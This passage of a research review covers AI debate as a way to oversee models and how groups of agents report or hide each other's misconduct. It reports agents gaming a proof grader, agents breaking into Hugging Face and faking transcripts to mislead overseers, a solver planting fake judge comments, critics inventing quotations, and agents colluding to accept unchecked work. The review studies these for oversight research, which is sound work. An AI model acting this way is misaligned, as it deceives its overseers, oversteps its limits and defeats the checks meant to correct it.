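| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline fell just short of significance, and its accuracy dropped slightly more after consultancy, from 84% to 77%. Gemma tended to side with whoever spoke first. It was right 68% of the time when the true side spoke first and 27% when the false side did, so most of its loss came from debates where the false side spoke first.

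Because the stronger models already knew most of the answers, the researchers also instructed some judges to hold the false broad belief. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but cut GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. The researchers prompted these judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction.

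Panels of model judges were better at reaching agreement than at finding the truth. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion cut accuracy from 49% to 44%. Even when consensus wasn't required, judges in the minority changed their answers three times as often as those in the majority (25% against 8%). Seven copies did no better than three, presumably because copies share the same errors. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

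### Rhetorical tricks

A liar can also try to win on style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's later speeches to use one of four tricks: anchoring the judge on early information, reasoning fallaciously, adding jargon or adding length. They did this for both sides. There were 68 debates in all, four of them unaltered, and 369 people each judged one.

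The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is half the difference between how often people chose a side when it used a trick and how often they chose it when its opponent did. Between otherwise evenly matched debaters, a trick would raise its user's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. Estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the sample was too small to establish an effect for any one of them.

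The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way, so these rhetorical tricks were not typical. The figure may be more relevant to a debater trained to win, which would also keep whatever sways judges. The longer speeches contained an extra supporting reason, which may explain some of the effect of length.

People judging the debates were right 63% of the time when the side arguing for the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, and the only two stories in which the true side spoke second may have been harder to judge. Overall, about half of the verdicts were right. Nobody judged a case without a debate, so the study shows how far tricks can move a verdict but not whether debate helped.

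Recognizing a trick may offer some protection. People who correctly identified the side using one chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people gave their verdict before they were asked which side used a trick, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

### A critic that checks the answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports more favorable results. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether the solution is correct and why. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison runs, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. It chooses its own answer, so it does not have to argue for one it considers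 false.

The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The table shows how much the critic changed this score. It also shows how often the judge tested the solution for itself, in a sample of transcripts where its verdict was right.

| Debater and judge | Change in score | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
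|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A simpler prompt for the judge halved the first pair's gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 points. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

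Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the other two, so the five pairs cannot show which one matters. In a June rewrite, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), they added mathematics problems and restated the condition as a minimum level of judge ability. The critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not told to mislead anyone, so it acted more like a second checker than an opponent.

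A judge that cannot check the arguments may gain much less. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak judges on 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges' accuracy averaged 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate. Most of that rise came from narrowing the choice to two answers, since picking one of the two at random would score 50%. Judges reached 57.0% when the two models argued separately and 62.1% when the models worked together to resolve their disagreement, but always trusting the better model would have scored 64.6%. Jiang and colleagues assumed that both models were honest. The models working together almost always agreed in the end and the judge almost always accepted their answer, so a dishonest model that persuaded its partner would usually have persuaded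 the judge too.

### Training by debate

A model trained to win a judge's approval may learn reward hacking, or exploiting errors in how its work is scored. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

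Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. The solver learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in nearly every answer. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak may be more useful in practice than raising the peak, because trainers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has begun to fall.

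The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, the judge favored longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critic quibbled over the wording of problems. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it still learned to attack them because attacking was rewarded more.

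Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply kept the weakened judge reliable for longer, although the solver used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*. Instead of training the models, they generated several answers and kept the one the judge rated highest, which takes less compute. Where this method exploited the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. Optimizing the critic as well as the proposer added little.

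Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research Update*, got a less encouraging result with a setup much like the Gemini one. Debate training made the solver's answers more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The researchers used less capable models and easier problems, and nobody has isolated why the two results differ.

### Why the studies disagree

Judges differed in what they knew beforehand. In the hidden-story trials, judges started out close to guessing, and the debaters could supply the missing facts. The model judges in Carro and colleagues' trial already had between 68% and 93% of the answers right, so there were more correct answers for a misleading debate to overturn than errors for a good one to fix. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, which removed more than a third of its errors.

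The tasks also differed in how much a judge could check. A judge can test a critic's counterexample by working through the program, but someone reading about American aviation policy in the 1970s can only decide which side sounds better informed. The detective stories fall in between, because judges could compare the two accounts but had not read the story. Even checkable arguments do not help a judge that merely repeats them, as gpt-oss-20B often did.

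Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more able than the judge. Kenton's 2024 trial found that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. On this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 is too close in ability to Opus 4.5, and Gemma is too far below it. But the explanation fits the other judges poorly, because people gained from debate even though they were presumably furthest below the debaters, and GPT-5.2 gained even though it is much closer to them.

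A model that has been prompted but not trained has had no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses. Arguing alone, it may do little to mislead the judge, which leaves a critic little to prevent. In the Gemini experiment, the critic's main benefit appeared only as training went on and the solver working without a critic learned to fool the judge. Training can also teach the critic to deceive, so results from untrained debaters may make debate look either worse or better as a training method than it is.

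### Testing against a speaker built to deceive

In the Gemini experiment, the critic was trained to mislead only when the solution was correct, because it then got more reward for persuading the judge to reject it. The solver had no such incentive to be wrong. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, but they still rewarded it for winning votes. The solver soon ignored the prompt and solved the problems, probably because correct answers won more easily. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test and leave deception that persists through training to future work.

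A harder test would reward the speaker only when the judge accepts a false claim, and would train it against that judge until it stops improving. Its honest opponent would need as much training, or the result would mostly reflect which side had practiced more. The deceiver should also be able to choose its claims. Carro and colleagues assigned the claims in their study, so their figures are for average lies, while a real deceiver would pick the subject on which the judge is easiest to fool.

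To test how far a deceiver can mislead a judge, researchers would need questions whose answers they know but the judge can't look up. They would also need to include honest speakers, because otherwise a judge could score well by rejecting everything. They could measure the distortion by comparing the verdicts with those of judges who hear an honest consultant. Including some judges the deceiver had never met would show whether its methods work on anyone else.

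Such a test would also need far more people than the 92 judges in Carro and colleagues' main debate group. Researchers need about 1,470 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 65% accuracy at the usual 5% significance threshold.

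## Agents that report each other's false claims

In a debate, the critic earns its reward by exposing the other side's errors. Most groups of agents have no critic, so others learn that a claim is false only if an agent that notices speaks up. In one case from 2026, about a quarter of the agents objected to their peers' cheating. In another that year, hundreds of agents joined in the misconduct and none told a human.

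### A hundred agents and 71 conjectures

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, describes a Google DeepMind experiment to see how a large group of agents would work together on mathematics (summarized in Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). A hundred agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 conjectures, ranging from simple to unsolved. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and an automatic grader accepted or rejected them.

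The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions said that the grader would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit. Constantin (2026) points out in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that only the grader enforced this rule.

In the first 57 minutes, the group correctly solved 37 conjectures. Then an agent called prover-theta found that the grader let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, so a conjecture could look the same but become trivially true. The system added the false proof to the library like any other, and other agents learned the trick there and later through private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 conjectures, about twice its earlier pace, although these were presumably harder.

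| Group | Agents | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick despite the rule |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62 | Never learned of it |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 24 (63%) objected. This was a single run with a single model, so the share could be quite different in another run.

Some of the agents that gave in had seen false proofs pass and decided that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Others had lost out to cheaters, because each accepted proof removed a conjecture from the pool. An agent could work honestly on a conjecture and then see another agent claim it with a fraction of the effort.

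### Why the warnings failed

The objectors tried several approaches. Prover-beta warned other agents privately, demanded disqualifications in bug reports and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho complained on the public board. Prover-phi guessed that the exercise might be a test of alignment, and asked the organizers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including two that had used the trick, proposed fixes to the grader.

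None of this stopped the cheating. The agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances to the organizers, but nobody monitored it during the run. They also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalize its author. When prover-rho posted its complaint, it wrote that all the problems were already gone. Public warnings can also teach the trick to agents that have not heard of it, though Clark does not say whether this happened.

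Anyone could easily have confirmed the complaints by opening a suspicious proof and seeing what was wrong with it. If the first complaint had automatically frozen the disputed proof until someone checked it, the trick would probably have spread less, but the same rule would let any agent freeze a rival's honest proof.

### A message board where no agent told a human

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of thousands of agents with a test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and many had tasks that were impossible under the rules. While looking for ways to cheat, some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent over 70,000 messages and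 files. Around 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn how the test would score them.

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it".

Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting humans to the misconduct. They found three to six, none of which tried. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. A few raised their concerns on the board instead, treating it as the authority. OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in ended.

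Objections between agents worked only occasionally. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering.

The agents also tried to mislead their overseers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small tests. The agents seldom wrote about deceiving people, but the altered transcripts would also have misled a person who relied on them.

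The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read, so they left most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

The two groups used different models and had different tasks, so it is unclear why they behaved so differently. The DeepMind agents had an explicit channel for complaints, and the honest ones had a reason to object because they lost problems to cheaters. On OpenAI's board, one agent's discovery could help all the others cheat. Agents also usually found the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so few of them may have been likely to object.

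### Checking as somebody's job

Problems can also go unreported in a group where no agent is cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

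Teams' programs caught fewer cases than single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five models), about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17.

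Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was about 24 points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. Differences in testing and noticing accounted for about 7 of those points, and differences in attempts to fix the problem accounted for another 13. Much of the gap therefore came from agents that saw a problem and ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

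The labels may overstate this effect because the model that assigned them had access to each run's final result. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Adding watchers can make it less likely that anyone tests the program. Suppose an agent working alone tests it 90% of the time. In a team of eight programmers who decide independently, each must test it at least 25% of the time to keep the chance that someone does at 90%. If each tests it only 10% of the time, that chance falls to 57%.

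Making one programmer responsible for safety, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Without the specification, having this programmer helped less reliably with two of the models. Group chat and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Catching more cases also meant treating more patients, which worsened results on the cost target.

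### Paying for reports

A designer can also reward agents for reporting. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes agents that are rewarded only for detecting misconduct, and a bounty for any agent whose accusation an overseer verifies.

The penalty for a false accusation determines how sure an agent must be before it reports. Suppose a verified report earns 10 and a false one costs 40. If the agent thinks its accusation is true with probability q, reporting pays when

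10q > 40(1 − q), and therefore q > 80%

If a false report cost only 10, reporting would pay at anything above 50%. With no penalty, the agent would gain by accusing everyone.

Agents may also stay silent to avoid retaliation. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme that hides the reporter's identity from the other agents and from the system's manager, and pays the reporter once the manager verifies the collusion. Anonymity makes false accusers harder to punish, unless reporters must put down a deposit that they lose if the accusation fails.

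Bounties work only if someone can eventually establish the truth. That was possible for the false proofs, but an overseer could not have verified an accusation against the liar in the turnip story.

### Scoring reports against each other

Peer scoring is meant to encourage honesty even when nobody can check the facts. It rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's report. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives an example that is not specific to AI.

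Two agents inspect a forklift that has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, neither finds a fault. If it is faulty, exactly one of them finds the fault, and each is equally likely to do so. An agent that finds a fault therefore knows that the other found none. An agent that finds no fault should think there is a 2/3 chance that the other found none either.

Rewarding the agents for agreeing would fail here, because the one that found the fault would know that the other was about to report "no fault" and would report the same. A rule that drops outlying reports could also discard a report of the fault.

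Peer scoring instead treats each report as a forecast. Reporting "fault" counts as being certain that the other agent will report "no fault". Reporting "no fault" counts as giving that a probability of 2/3. The score is

2 × (probability the forecast gave to the other agent's actual report) − (sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities)

For a report of "no fault", the sum of squares is 4/9 + 1/9, or 5/9. If the other agent also reports "no fault", the score is 4/3 − 5/9, or 7/9. The full set of scores is:

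| Agent's report | Other reports "no fault" | Other reports "fault" |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found a fault earns 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. An agent that found none earns 5/9 on average by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a fault. Hiding a fault and inventing one each earn 2/9 less than reporting honestly, so the score discourages both.

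This calculation requires the designer to know what each agent should expect of the other. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate language model to estimate those probabilities. The model estimates how likely one agent's answer is, first without seeing another agent's answer and then after seeing it. The second agent earns more the more its answer raises the estimate:

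score = log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained to give deceptive answers. This restored most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. A language model asked to judge answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

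### Agreeing on the same lie

Two agents can earn more from the forklift scores by lying together. If both always report "no fault", each earns 7/9, or about 0.78, every time. Honest agents find no fault three quarters of the time and earn 5/9 on average when they do, and they earn 1 the rest of the time. That comes to

3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 1 = 2/3, or about 0.67

So both agents gain from the pact to hide every fault. It is not an equilibrium in a single inspection, because an agent whose partner always says "no fault" can earn 1 by saying "fault". But agents that work together repeatedly can enforce it, much as they can enforce a promise. An agent that breaks the pact gains 2/9 once. If both agents then go back to honest reporting, that agent earns 1/9 less in each later inspection than it would have under the pact. The pact can therefore last if the agents expect at least two more inspections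 together.

Another pact, in which one agent always says "no fault" and the other always says "fault", needs no enforcement because neither agent gains by changing its own report. The reports then contain no information about the forklift. Each agent averages only 5/9, less than it would get by being honest, so the agents have less reason to seek out this arrangement.

Qiu and colleagues prove that under their score, honesty is an equilibrium that scores at least as high as any other when all the models share the same beliefs about each other's answers. They also show that a large and varied group can compensate for some differences in those beliefs. Their theorems cover one agent changing its strategy, but not several agents coordinating.

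Language models can develop a similar habit when they check each other's work. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), two agents each decided whether to accept the other's check of a computer program. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading the complete log of the work, but the log was too long to send, so the agents should always have rejected. Accepting usually earned more, however, and pairs learned to accept each other's summaries.

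Cahyono then told pairs that had formed this habit that the reward had stopped. Both agents still accepted in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Replacing one agent helped only when the reward had stopped. The newcomer then followed the rule, although its partner often did not. When the reward continued, the habit returned within five rounds in at least half of each model's runs. When the reward had stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the habit in every case.

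These agents were ignoring a rule, which is less serious than agreeing to hide known faults. When Cahyono planted faulty work and let the agents send complete logs, they accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. The results show that agents can become lax about checking, but are weak evidence that they would cover up a fault they had seen.

### When peer scoring works on agents of unknown loyalty

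Bergemann and colleagues study a designer who does not know what the agents want or what they can do. They call each combination of an agent's aims, abilities and beliefs a type. They prove that the designer can make honest reporting, followed by any behavior the agents are capable of, an equilibrium under these conditions:

- There are at least two agents.
- The designer has a finite list of possible types, and each agent is sure that the others are on it.
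- Each possible type of an agent has a different belief about the other agents' types, and the designer knows these beliefs.
- Rewards cost the designer nothing and can be as large as necessary, and so can penalties.

The designer multiplies the peer score by a large number and subtracts whatever the agent would privately gain from the prescribed action. Any other action brings an unlimited penalty. In the forklift example, both agents might want the machine approved whatever its condition, but the subtraction cancels that benefit, so only the score motivates them.

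The multiplier must be at least M/d, where M is the most an agent could otherwise gain by misreporting its type, and d is the smallest squared distance between two types' beliefs. In the forklift example, d is 2/9, so if M is 10, the multiplier must be at least 45. If the two types instead gave "no fault" probabilities of 51% and 50%, d would be 0.0002 and the multiplier would have to be at least 50,000.

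The condition about beliefs is hard to meet. A loyal agent and a disloyal one that have seen the same evidence may expect the same of their colleagues, in which case the designer cannot use the peer score to tell them apart. A disloyal agent might have different beliefs because it expects copies of itself to be disloyal too, but the designer would need to know what those beliefs were. An agent might also not care about the reward, or care about it only up to a point.

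Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. It shows that honesty can be an equilibrium, but it does not rule out other equilibria, and agents could still enforce a pact between themselves.

### More watchers, more accusations

Suppose each of 20 agents has a 30% chance of noticing a violation and a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent. If they act independently, at least one will almost certainly notice a violation, but an honest agent also has an 18% chance of being accused. Requiring two accusations before anyone acts cuts the honest agent's risk to 1.7% and still catches 99% of violations.

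The same rule works much less well if the watchers are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring two accusations also lets two colluding agents frame an honest one, and waiting for the second accusation takes time. Using different models should reduce shared mistakes but may not prevent collusion. In Cahyono's experiment, the habit of accepting unverified work returned within five rounds in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model and the reward continued.

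The harm from a false accusation depends on what it triggers. If a report only prompts someone to open a disputed proof, an error wastes a few minutes, and even a watcher that is often wrong can be useful. Automated lie detectors can help choose which reports to examine first. If a report can get an agent suspended or its work deleted, dishonest agents can use reports against honest ones. They can also report under another agent's name. On OpenAI's message board, one agent accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages, but at least one agent later acted on a signed message without checking the signature.
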